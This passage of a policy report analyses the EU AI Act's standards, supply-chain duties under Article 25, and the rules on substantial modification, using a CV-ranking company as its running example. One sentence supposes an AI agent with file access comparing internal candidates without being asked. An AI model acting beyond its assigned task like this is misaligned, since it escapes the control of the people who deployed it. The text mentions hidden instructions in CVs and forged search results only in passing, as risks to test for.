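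The standard applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. It contains requirements and guidance for setting up, running and updating a quality management system. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the consultation draft as turning Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation, the system's lifecycle and evidence. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity must comply with the mandatory clauses, which use the word "shall".

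The ranking company's rule that it must fix its thresholds before testing shows how such controls could work:

- **Governance:** a named manager approves each threshold.
- **Documentation:** a written procedure explains how the company chooses thresholds and who may change them.
- **Lifecycle:** the company reviews the thresholds whenever it replaces the language model.
- **Evidence:** dated records show that staff followed the procedure for the version on sale.

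An auditor could check all four in an afternoon, but none of them would show whether the chosen threshold was too lenient. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* says the standard will give consumers stronger safeguards against unfair AI. But the standard regulates how a company organises its work on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, so the presumption of conformity for the software itself will have to come from the other standards.

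### ISO/IEC 42001 and codes of practice

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission considered using the standard for Article 17 but decided against it because the two differ fundamentally in their concept of risk and their overall aims.

International management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about whether an organisation will achieve its objectives, while the AI Act addresses harm to other people. If software wrongly rejects an applicant who never finds out, the applicant has suffered a harm under the Act, but the error poses almost no risk to the company's objectives. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can probably reuse many of its procedures, such as document control and internal audits, but it will have to redo the risk analysis from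 the applicant's point of view.

The code of practice that the Commission points to under the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, so it may concern the firm that supplies the ranking company's language model. The Commission presents the code as a practical compliance tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but European Parliament Research points out that only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models.

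### What the Commission can do if standards do not arrive

Article 41 allows the Commission to write the technical rules itself, as common specifications, if two conditions are met. First, the standards organisations must have refused its request, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that do not match the request or fail to address fundamental rights adequately. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a suitable standard, with none expected within a reasonable time.

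Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards but leave providers less freedom, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later publishes a reference to a suitable harmonised standard in the Official Journal, it must repeal the specifications that the standard replaces.

CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadlines, so the Commission could argue that it may already adopt common specifications. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, but it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It wanted to keep supporting JTC 21 and suggested that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps in the meantime. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it creates no presumption of conformity, and a provider of biometric systems cannot use it to qualify for self-assessment.

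Article 42 contains two narrower presumptions that do not depend on JTC 21. A system with a certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers it. A system trained and tested on data reflecting the setting of its intended use counts as meeting Article 10(4), which requires data to suit that setting. The second presumption saves little work. If the ranking company sells to Spanish hospitals, it has to show that its test CVs reflect applications to those hospitals, which is nearly what Article 10(4) already requires.

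### How late standards moved the deadlines

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline set in the Commission's 2023 request for standards. In June the Commission updated the request to match the final text of the AI Act and extended the deadline to August, but CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. By then, the high-risk duties were due to begin in less than a year.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC responded with a measure they called exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that succeeds in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. This saves months, but a flaw raised during the enquiry may remain in a standard that already has legal effect. EN 18286 did not need the shortcut, since the members approved it in a formal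 vote, according to Danish Standards.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for the Act to be paused for two years. They argued that companies could not prepare properly for rules whose details were missing. A provider that built its own tests in 2025 might have to replace them once the standards appeared. Digital rights groups opposed the delay because they feared that people would go without protection for longer and that lawmakers would weaken the Act once they reopened it.

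On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed making the start date of the duties depend on the availability of standards. The duties would begin six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available for Annex III uses, and twelve months after for Annex I products. Even without this confirmation, they would begin no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

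The Parliament and the Council accepted a delay but rejected a start date that depended on when the Commission was satisfied with the standards. They kept the two final dates and made them fixed. Companies now know when their duties begin, but they lose the assurance that standards will exist by then, because the duties start even if JTC 21 is late again.

The case for postponement was strongest for companies that need standards to assess their own products, such as some makers of biometric systems and toys. Without standards, they would all have needed notified bodies at once, and few were available. The case was weaker for the ranking company, which may assess its own software whether or not standards exist. The Act already specified in 2024 that the company would have to test for bias, document the results and design for human oversight. Standards would have reduced its legal uncertainty,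 but it could have started this work without them. Postponement also makes its applicants wait longer for the Act's protection.

In recital 21 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council also want the Commission to request joint standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law, so that a lift manufacturer, for example, does not have to test and document the same thing twice. These are supposed to build on the referenced AI standards, most of which do not exist yet, so manufacturers cannot count on having the joint standards by August 2028.

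### Who writes the standards?

Setting a limit on how differently a system may treat men and women means making a decision about equality, even when the limit is part of a technical standard. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a group that monitors corporate lobbying, objects that private bodies dominated by industry are making such decisions with little transparency. It names Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google among the companies deeply involved, and warns that they favour light standards that could leave the Act with little force.

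The group and the Commission disagree even about who sits on the committee. *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025) gives the group's count, in which 54 of JTC 21's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, or 55% together. The Commission cites a spring 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

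Neither figure is conclusive, because Corporate Europe Observatory relied on interviews, social media and public documents, and the questionnaire relied on experts' descriptions of themselves. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list omits professional affiliations. An "independent" expert may also have corporate clients, so the group wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

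Votes and money probably matter more than the number of seats. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) described its difficulties in slides for a January seminar, published by CEN-CENELEC (2026). National standards bodies cast the votes, and ETUC does not have enough experts to send one for each of the 34 members. It can issue a formal opinion, but it says this right has "limited teeth". The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, not only those for AI. A large technology company could spend as much on a few full-time specialists.

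The Commission replies mainly that the work needs technical expertise, much of it in industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that other interests have some influence. The association for small businesses leads the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. According to CEN-CENELEC, the consumer association ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

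Public bodies can also check the standards. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers but do not draft the texts, and the Commission can refuse to reference a standard. The Parliament or a member state can formally object to one that the Commission has accepted. The Ombudsman investigated a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and, in a decision of 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. The decision's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), concludes that the Commission subjects standards to "meaningful substantive review" before approving them.

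These replies are convincing for questions of measurement. Engineers from industry are well placed to decide how many test CVs a reliable detection rate requires, but they have no special authority to decide how large a gap between men and women is tolerable. A review by officials does not change who made the first choice. Leaving limits out of the standards does not solve the problem, because each provider then sets its own, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect will happen for accuracy.

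It would be more accountable to keep measurement in the standards and settle the most important limits in public. The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, takes a similar view of employment in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, insisting that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights. The Commission could set limits that the legislator did not set by using common specifications, which Article 41 expressly allows where standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. It would still have to choose figures that nobody has agreed on, but it would answer to the Parliament for them.

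### Who can read them?

Companies normally buy standards from their national standards body, and copyright restricts what they may do with the text. This is awkward when the text determines whether a product complies with the law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety, but the Commission refused.

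On 5 March 2024, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in free access to the law required the Commission to disclose them. The judgment built on *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case in which the Court had already treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law.

In the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is referenced in the Official Journal. A rejected applicant or a trade union can therefore request EN 18286 now, but not the draft standard on bias. The right to read a standard does not include the right to republish it. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) recommends easier public access to standards.

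Papers from the drafting process are harder to obtain. The *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the trade union confederation, reminds readers that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers them to their national standards body for details. If participants use information from a discussion beyond what is in the official minutes, a code of conduct also forbids them to reveal who took part without those people's consent.

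The Commission argues that the Court's judgment cannot apply to drafts, minutes and agendas, because they have no legal effect and disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In a letter of May 2026, the European Ombudsman noted that the Court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The November decision also left that question open, but it encouraged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency and suggested ways to do so.

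The Commission's reading fits the Court's reasoning, which rests on the legal effects of finished standards. But it lets outsiders find out who argued for a limit, and why, only if the participants choose to publish that information. A trade union that wants a stricter bias standard will have to comment during the consultation, when it can read the draft but not the discussions behind it.

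## Models and components from other suppliers

The standards will describe how the ranking company should test its software, but the company did not build the language model that the software mainly relies on. It sends CVs to the supplier's computers and gets scores back. It cannot see the training data, the parameters or the supplier's own test results. The company is still responsible for the whole product, so it cannot defend itself by blaming the supplier if the model underrates foreign degrees.

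The Commission gave this problem little attention in its 2021 proposal. Engler and Renda, writing for the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank, criticised the proposal for assuming a simple chain in which one company sells the system and is responsible for it. They described seven ways companies can divide the work in practice. The final Act deals with supply chains mainly in Article 25, which the 2026 amendment tightened.

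### When a customer or reseller becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other firm takes on the provider's duties in any of these situations:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A recruitment agency might resell the ranking software under its own brand. Its contract with the ranking company can allocate the duties differently.
- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system**, which broadly means a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose.
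- **It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.** A firm might turn a general chat assistant into a tool for filtering CVs.

Article 25(3) sets a separate rule for makers of regulated products. For example, a lift manufacturer that buys an AI door controller and sells it in a lift under its own name is the controller's provider.

Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) describes a retailer that buys software for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider and require it to assess the changed software itself.

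It is less clear what happens if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights in the software's settings menu. A vendor that offers such a menu should test the settings it allows, or lock the ones it has not tested. Otherwise its customers can make the software discriminate without knowing they have changed anything important.

Changes of purpose are even harder to identify, because they can happen without anyone deciding to make them. Staff may start by using a chat assistant to summarise CVs and later use it to compare candidates. An AI agent with access to a company's files might compare internal candidates during a broader task without being asked. Schnurr notes that Article 25(1) does not suit systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. An employer that notices such comparisons and keeps using them would still struggle to argue that it had not changed the purpose.

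### What the original provider must hand over

When another firm becomes the provider, the original provider loses that status for the system concerned but has to cooperate with its successor. The 2024 text described this duty in general terms. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online version of the amended text, it now includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with the provider's duties
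- known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

If the vendor knows that its software misreads two-column CVs, it must tell the retailer. Supplying the technical file that the new provider needs could be a burden for the maker of a chat assistant, which never had to write one because its product was never high-risk.

The original provider can opt out by clearly specifying that customers must not change its system into a high-risk one. This makes sense only for a change of purpose, because in the other two situations the system is already high-risk. Schnurr points out that the Act does not settle where the restriction must appear, or whether the provider must back it up with technical measures. Read literally, the opt-out cancels all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. But the paragraph's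 closing words mention only cooperation and documents, so the opt-out probably removes only those duties.

The Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original provider about the change. The maker of a chat assistant with thousands of customers may never find out that one of them has built a recruitment tool with it, so the new provider has to ask for help.

### The written agreement with suppliers

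The ranking company bought a model and built its own product rather than taking over someone else's high-risk system, so Article 25(4) is the most relevant paragraph for it. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply fully with the Act.

The duty covers tools, services, components, processes and AI models, which the 2026 amendment added by name. Recital 88, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 88*, mentions suppliers that help with training, testing and evaluation, so a firm that labels test CVs is included. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during negotiations on the amendment that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to makers of general-purpose models and to penalise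 breaches.

Free and open-source components are exempt, so the company needs no agreement for an open-source program that extracts text from PDFs. The exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models. The developer of an open-source model is usually exempt from the Act's duty to give information to companies that build on it, but paragraph 4 appears to require a written agreement between the developer and each of those companies that makes a high-risk system. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot realistically do this, and the Commission's guidelines on Article 25 will need to address the problem. An open model has a practical advantage for the ranking company, which can run it on its own computers, test it as much as it likes and keep the same version for years.

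#### Who can be fined

The European Parliament and Council made breaches of paragraphs 2 and 4 punishable by fines. The ranking company and its supplier must both make the agreement, so an authority can fine both if there is none.

Some suppliers may fall outside the new provision on fines, which refers to "providers and operators". The developer of a general-purpose model is a provider, but a firm that only labels CVs or rents out computers is neither a provider nor an operator under the Act's definitions. If the labelling firm refuses to sign, the ranking company may be the only one the authority can fine.

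Article 25 starts to apply to recruitment software on 2 December 2027, the same day the company's own duties begin. But the company needs the supplier's help months earlier to finish its tests, and until Article 25 applies, it has to rely on its contract and on the separate rules for models.

### What model makers must disclose

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2025, but for models that were on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

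Annex XII sets out the minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and the ways in which the provider distributes the model
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- its architecture and number of parameters
- the formats of its inputs and outputs, and their maximum size
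- the instructions, tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it
- the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and how the provider selected and prepared them.

The list contains no accuracy figures, bias tests or known failures. The ranking company could learn from it the maximum CV length the model can read, but not whether the model reads women's and men's CVs equally well. But Article 53 also has a broader aim, which CMS's *General-purpose AI models* summarises as giving system providers enough information about the model's capabilities and limitations. A supplier that has found a serious bias in its model would therefore have a weak case for withholding that finding on the grounds that Annex XII does not mention bias. It would have a much stronger case for refusing to run new tests for one customer.

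#### If the company adapts the model

The ranking company might train the model further on old job applications, a process called fine-tuning. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Orrick, says that a company can become the provider of a new model if its modification uses a third of the computation that went into the original. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that this threshold is only indicative. A company that becomes a model provider this way has duties only for its own changes, such as documenting the data it added.

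Fine-tuning is unlikely to bring the company close to the threshold. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If the supplier trained the model on 15 trillion words, the threshold would be about 5 trillion words. Ten million CVs of 1,000 words each contain 10 billion words, or 0.2% of the threshold. But if the company fine-tuned the model, it would be training a model itself, so it could no longer argue that Article 10's data rules apply only to its test data.

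### What importers and distributors must check

An importer is an EU firm that places on the market a system bearing the name of a company outside the EU. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, it must first verify that the provider has:

- carried out the right conformity assessment
- drawn up the technical documentation
- affixed the CE mark and supplied the declaration and the instructions for use
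- appointed a representative in the EU.

The importer adds its own name and address, and keeps the declaration, the instructions and any notified body's certificate for ten years.

A distributor is any other firm in the supply chain that makes the system available, such as a reseller of office software. It must check the mark, the declaration, the instructions and the contact details, and verify that the provider has a quality management system. A small reseller can hardly verify that system without asking for evidence.

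Neither firm has to test the software or judge the provider's thresholds. But a distributor that has reason to think a system breaches the requirements must stop selling it and ensure that copies already sold are corrected, withdrawn or recalled. A reseller whose customers complain that the software rejects nearly all older applicants would have such a reason. If a Californian provider sells online directly to European employers, there may be no importer or distributor, only the provider's representative in the EU. Under Article 22, the representative's mandate must include verifying that the declaration and technical documentation exist and that the provider carried out an appropriate conformity assessment.

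### What the ranking company can ask for

The table compares what the company needs with what the law offers. "The agreement" means the written agreement under Article 25(4).

| What the company needs | What the law gives it | What it must find out itself |
|---|---|---|
| How the model takes in text | Formats and maximum input size (Annex XII) | Whether the model reads long or oddly laid-out CVs correctly |
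| What the model learned from | Type and origin of the training data (Annex XII) | Whether the data left gaps that affect its applicants |
| Bias that the supplier has already found | No express right, but a strong case for including it in the agreement | Detection rates for each group in the finished software |
| Known failures and security weaknesses | A general account of limitations (Article 53), details through the agreement | Failures specific to ranking, such as hidden instructions in CVs |
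| Enough access to run its tests | Technical access through the agreement | The test results |
| Records of what happened inside the supplier's service | Relevant logs, if the agreement covers them | Its own record of every CV sent and score received |
| Warning of changes to the model | No express right; the agreement should require it | Whether the scores have changed |

The ranking company can measure the software's accuracy without the supplier's help, because it can test the finished product. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that information from suppliers is still useful for finding out why a system fails. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could tell customers which events tend to worsen performance and what serious incidents have occurred in other customers' systems that use the same model. The information about incidents is especially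 valuable because the company has no other way to learn that a competitor's software has gone wrong.

The company also needs to know whether its test CVs were in the model's training data, because the model may do better on those than on new applicants' CVs. This is a risk with CVs from a public collection, and information on where the training data came from may not be detailed enough to rule it out. Using unpublished CVs is safer.

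Suppliers can refuse some requests. On Schnurr's reading, a request must be necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and the more a component influences the system's risks, the more the provider may ask. This would rule out a demand for "everything about the model" but allow a question about bias tests in French if the provider sells its software in France and has to report accuracy for specific groups.

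Suppliers may also want to protect trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4, though recital 88 does protect those of suppliers. Schnurr suggests publishing harmless information, sharing sensitive details under a confidentiality agreement, and letting a trusted third party check the most sensitive ones. The third party could, for example, examine the supplier's internal bias tests and confirm the results to the ranking company.

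### A supplier that forbids high-risk use

If the supplier's terms ban the use of its model in recruitment, the ranking company should know this before it starts, because Annex XII requires the supplier to disclose its acceptable use policy. If the company uses the model anyway, it breaks its contract and may suddenly lose access.

It is less certain whether the supplier still has to cooperate, because paragraph 2 contains an opt-out but paragraph 4 does not. Schnurr argues that suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk use under paragraph 4 as well, because otherwise duties designed for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services. Banning high-risk use would not protect a supplier that has a contract concerning the high-risk system and knew of and accepted this use. Marketing the model to recruiters could be evidence that the supplier did know and accept it. Schnurr's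 papers belong to a project that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, though the views are Schnurr's own. Microsoft would benefit from this reading because it sells access to AI models.

The papers appeared in June 2026, before the amendment was final, and the final text makes Schnurr's position harder to defend. The European Parliament and Council replaced paragraph 2 and the main rule in paragraph 4 but kept the opt-out only in paragraph 2, so a court could well conclude that they meant to leave it out of paragraph 4. DATUREX's *Recital 85* also reproduces a passage under which providers of general-purpose systems are expected to cooperate closely with high-risk providers unless the Act provides otherwise.

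Even so, it would be unfair to fine a supplier for having no agreement with a customer that hid a forbidden use. The most sensible result would be to excuse suppliers that did not know about the use, but not those that knew and kept taking the fees. On either reading, the ranking company needs a supplier that allows use in recruitment, because it is unlikely to get the help it needs from one that doesn't.

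### A model that changes without notice

A supplier may replace its model overnight. The ranking company's tests showed that its software finds 80 of 100 suitable applicants. With the new model, the software might find 70 or 90, and nobody at the company would know.

Article 25 does not expressly require suppliers to announce updates. But the agreement must enable the company to comply fully with the Act, and Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's lifetime. An agreement that lets the supplier change the model without telling the company arguably does not enable full compliance. Schnurr recommends that suppliers send this kind of information unprompted, since customers cannot ask about changes they don't know about.

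The company could ask for numbered versions, three months' notice of changes, and access to the old version until it has finished testing the new one. It should also have its own way to detect changes. For example, it could run the same 200 CVs through the software every night and compare the scores with earlier ones. If scores normally vary by no more than two points and 60 of them have moved by more than five, the model has probably changed. The rules on substantial modification determine whether the company then needs a new conformity assessment.

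An update to one supplier's system can also disrupt another supplier's product. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetics, the third uses it to set alarm thresholds on the ward, and the fourth plans beds based partly on the third system's output. The first vendor then recalibrates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The ward alarms may now go off too late or too often, even though their vendor has changed nothing. Each vendor may be able to show that its own product complies, and Article 25 does not settle who is responsible for the combination. The hospital could reduce the risk by requiring every vendor to announce updates and by testing the four systems together after each update.

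### Agents that use outside tools

Suppose the ranking company turns its software into an agent that uses a search engine to look up applicants' former employers. Nannini and colleagues found that, by early 2026, the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents.

Article 25(4) is hard to apply to the search engine. Read literally, it requires a written agreement, because the search engine is a service used in a high-risk system. The open-source exemption does not help, because a service that is free to use is not usually open-source. Yet the search company does not know that it is helping to rank job applicants, and the connection lasts only a moment. Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible in such cases and would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system.

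This limit is practical, but it leaves some of the least reliable inputs not covered by any agreement. For example, an applicant's former employer may be a small firm in Ghana with no website, and the agent may lower the applicant's score because it finds nothing about the firm. The ranking company is responsible for that result whether or not the search company has any obligations to it.

The company can test for such problems by removing some of the agent's search results, or replacing them with outdated or forged ones, and measuring how the ranking changes. It can also restrict the agent to a short list of tools whose suppliers have signed agreements. This would make the agent less capable, but the loss is small in recruitment because a person can check the facts about the few applicants on the shortlist.

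### Do companies get enough information?

There is better evidence on why information gets lost than on how often this happens. Schnurr uses simplified examples and does not measure what information companies receive, but reports that firms building on others' AI are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk rules.

One reason is that supply chains are long. Many companies use a model through a cloud platform and have no contract with its developer. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's papers, observes that the Act barely addresses these platforms, although they could be important for sharing information and monitoring risks. Suppose the ranking company uses a platform that combines two models and three data sources, each from a different firm. The company would need six contracts to have a separate agreement with the platform and each supplier. Schnurr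 prefers a chain, in which the company contracts only with the platform, and the platform collects information from its own suppliers.

A chain of suppliers is easier to manage, but Article 25(4) requires an agreement only between the high-risk provider and its suppliers, and mostly doesn't cover what those suppliers owe each other. The platform can pass on only what the developers have given it. The ranking company should therefore find out who developed each model and ask them directly for the Annex XII information, which Article 53 entitles it to as a company building on the model.

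Another reason is bargaining power. A startup that spends a few thousand euros a month on a large supplier's model normally has to accept the supplier's standard terms. Article 25(4) requires an agreement but gives the startup no quick way to obtain one. The new fines give the supplier a reason to negotiate, but complaints may be rare, because a startup that complains to an authority invites scrutiny of its own file and depends on the supplier to stay in business. The imbalance is worse if the supplier sells a competing recruitment tool, because its engineers know the model's weaknesses and it gains nothing by explaining them to a rival.

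Suppliers are also reasonably concerned about the workload. If 200 customers each send 30 questions, a supplier has to write 6,000 answers. Schnurr warns that suppliers may stop serving high-risk providers if the duties seem uncertain or excessive, which would be particularly harmful in fields such as medicine. Startups would then have fewer models to choose from, despite having more legal rights.

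Standard documents would help both suppliers and startups. A supplier could prepare one set of answers for each version of its model. The AI Office may also publish free, voluntary template contract terms. A startup could propose these neutral terms instead of the supplier's own, although the supplier could refuse them. The startup has the most leverage before it chooses a model, so it should send its questions to several suppliers then and count missing answers against them.

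## Changes after assessment and systems already on the market

Suppose the ranking company's supplier replaces the language model three months after the company finishes its assessment and starts selling. Whether the company needs a new assessment depends on what changed and on what it wrote in its file beforehand. Only certificates from notified bodies expire, after four or five years. An assessment under internal control has no end date, so the declaration the company signs in 2027 could still be valid in 2037.

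Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", even if only existing customers will use the changed system.

### What counts as a substantial modification

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke publishes, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system that meets all of these conditions:

- It happens after release.
- It was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment".
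- It affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning a change in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader first assessment costs more but covers more later updates. A sentence such as "we may update any part of the software" would not be enough, because the provider would not have assessed any specific change. A useful plan describes the change, the tests the new version must pass and the limits it must stay within.

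The Act is less clear about when a change "affects" compliance. Recital 128 is broader than the definition because it calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a new operating system or software architecture, "may affect" compliance. The article prevails over the recital, but a provider cannot know whether a change affects compliance until it has tested the new version.

The concept comes from older product law. According to Schnurr, the Blue Guide, the Commission's 2022 guide to EU product rules, treats a changed product as new if the change goes beyond the original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The Blue Guide also lets manufacturers reuse existing tests and documents in a new assessment for anything the change does not affect. The Commission is preparing guidelines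 on how the concept applies to AI.

### Five changes to ranking software

**Retraining on new data.** One of Schnurr's examples is ranking software that an employer regularly retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. The data are of the same kind, but performance may shift slightly between groups. Suppose the first assessment allowed yearly retraining as long as the software still found at least 75% of suitable men and 75% of suitable women. A version that finds 79% of the men and 77% of the women is a planned change. One that finds 84% and 70% falls outside the plan and raises doubts about compliance, so the provider has to keep the old version, correct the new one or carry out a new assessment.

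**Replacing the language model.** The ranking company cannot know in 2027 how a model from 2029 will behave, so it can plan the replacement only by documenting the tests that any new model must pass. An authority might object that this plans for a replacement without specifying what will change. The company has a good argument that it planned the change if the new model does the same job and passes every original test. That argument fails if the new model also lets the software do something new, such as score video interviews.

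Many small updates can add up to a large change. If the company allows each update to lower the detection rate by up to two percentage points from the previous version, five updates could take it from 80% to 70% without breaking the rule. The company should therefore compare every update with the version it assessed. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office could require a periodic check on whether a series of updates amounts to a substantial change, but notes that this would add to providers' workload.

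**A new language or country.** According to its instructions, the company tested the software only in English, French and Spanish. Adding German changes the conditions of use, which are part of the intended purpose, and the company has no evidence that the software works in German. Unless the company planned for this change, it needs a new assessment. Selling the French version in Belgium is harder to classify because the software stays the same, and the definition covers only changes "to an AI system". But Article 10 requires test data that suit the place of use, so the company should test the software on Belgian CVs before selling it there. Schnurr finds a similar uncertainty when an employer extends software from entry-level jobs to all jobs, because both uses fall under the same entry in Annex III.

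If the software keeps learning and adjusts itself after every recruiter's decision, it has no separate versions to assess. The provider has to set limits in advance, test the software at fixed intervals and return it to an earlier state if it crosses a limit.

Software companies often test an update by sending it to a random share of users. Schnurr notes that such a trial could count either as development or as use of a modified system. If the ranking company sends 5% of applications to a new model and employers act on the scores, the trial affects real applicants. The company can avoid this by running the new model in the background without showing employers its scores, as it might in a trial before release.

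### When is a changed system still the same system?

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats this partly as a philosophical question. In one example, a hospital uses software to prioritize emergency patients. After a respiratory disease brings in many more older patients, the provider retrains the software overnight for about a month, adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and changes how the software explains its decisions. Hospital engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians consider it a different system that needs a new assessment.

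A system passes Ferrario's test if it keeps the same function, the same requirements for working properly, and the same level of performance against them. The hospital's software fails unless the provider planned the changes, because the age constraints and new explanations alter the requirements. The AI Act would probably lead to the same result, since the changes concern accuracy, data and transparency.

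Ferrario proposes combining accuracy, safety, fairness and other properties into one score with a few broad bands, so that small fluctuations don't each lead to a new assessment. The provider would consider a new assessment when the system dropped a band. This would be easier to audit than a test based on the word "affected", but it fits the Act badly because a high-risk system has to meet each requirement, and a combined score could let better accuracy make up for worse discrimination. Separate bands for each requirement would avoid this.

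Ferrario also warns that vague rules may encourage competing companies to exploit the ambiguity to avoid reassessment. He also doubts that any provider can foresee every permissible change. Both points are plausible, particularly under internal control, where the company that would pay for the new assessment also decides whether it needs one.

### Should an assessment expire?

An assessment can go out of date even if the software never changes. For example, if most applicants start writing their CVs with AI, the CVs may become so similar that screening software can no longer pick out the strong candidates. The company has not modified the software, so Article 43(4) does not apply.

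deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a different kind of claim. The company would state a maximum failure rate for a specified mix of cases, with a level of statistical confidence and an expiry date. In the paper's standard example, the limit is 5% and an auditor checks 400 cases. The system passes with at most 11 failures, or 2.75%. The margin keeps the chance of passing a system that really fails in 5% of cases or more below 2.5%.

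The paper criticises the AI Act for setting neither a confidence level nor an expiry date. The criticism is fair for internal control, but it overlooks the fact that certificates from notified bodies expire.

deVadoss would also treat any change to the system's configuration as a modification, including a change to its prompts or tools. This would end arguments about what is substantial, but a company that repaired a security flaw would need a new audit, and some companies would put off the repair. Frequent audits also create a statistical problem. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification in which about 30% of the versions were exactly at the failure limit and should not have passed. When the auditor applied the same test each time, at least one of these versions passed in 23% of the simulations. Halving the permitted error after each round cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the acceptable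 versions passed.

Audits can also miss failures that affect small groups. If a group makes up 1% of cases and the system fails in 15% of that group's cases, the system still passes an audit of 400 cases 85% of the time. Checking that group properly would take 31,200 cases. All these figures come from simulations, and deVadoss tested no real AI system. In hiring, someone would also have to decide which rejections count as failures.

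The expiry date is the most useful part of the proposal and does not depend on the rest. Requiring the ranking company to repeat its existing tests every year on recent applications would reveal the problem with AI-written CVs and cost much less than a new audit after every change.

### Monitoring after release

The Act addresses changing conditions through post-market monitoring. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, from deployers and other sources, and to check that the system still meets the requirements. The provider describes how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The European Parliament and Council made the Commission's template for this plan voluntary so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisations.

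The ranking company could ask two recruiters to read a random sample of 200 applications that the software rejected. In its original test, the software rejected 850 people, 20 of whom were suitable, so the sample should contain about five suitable applicants. If the recruiters find 15, the software is wrongly rejecting about three times as many suitable applicants as expected. The company then has to add the cause to its risk assessment under Article 9, correct the software and check whether the correction is a substantial modification. The company can run this check on rejected applications only if employers share them, so its contracts should require employers to do so.

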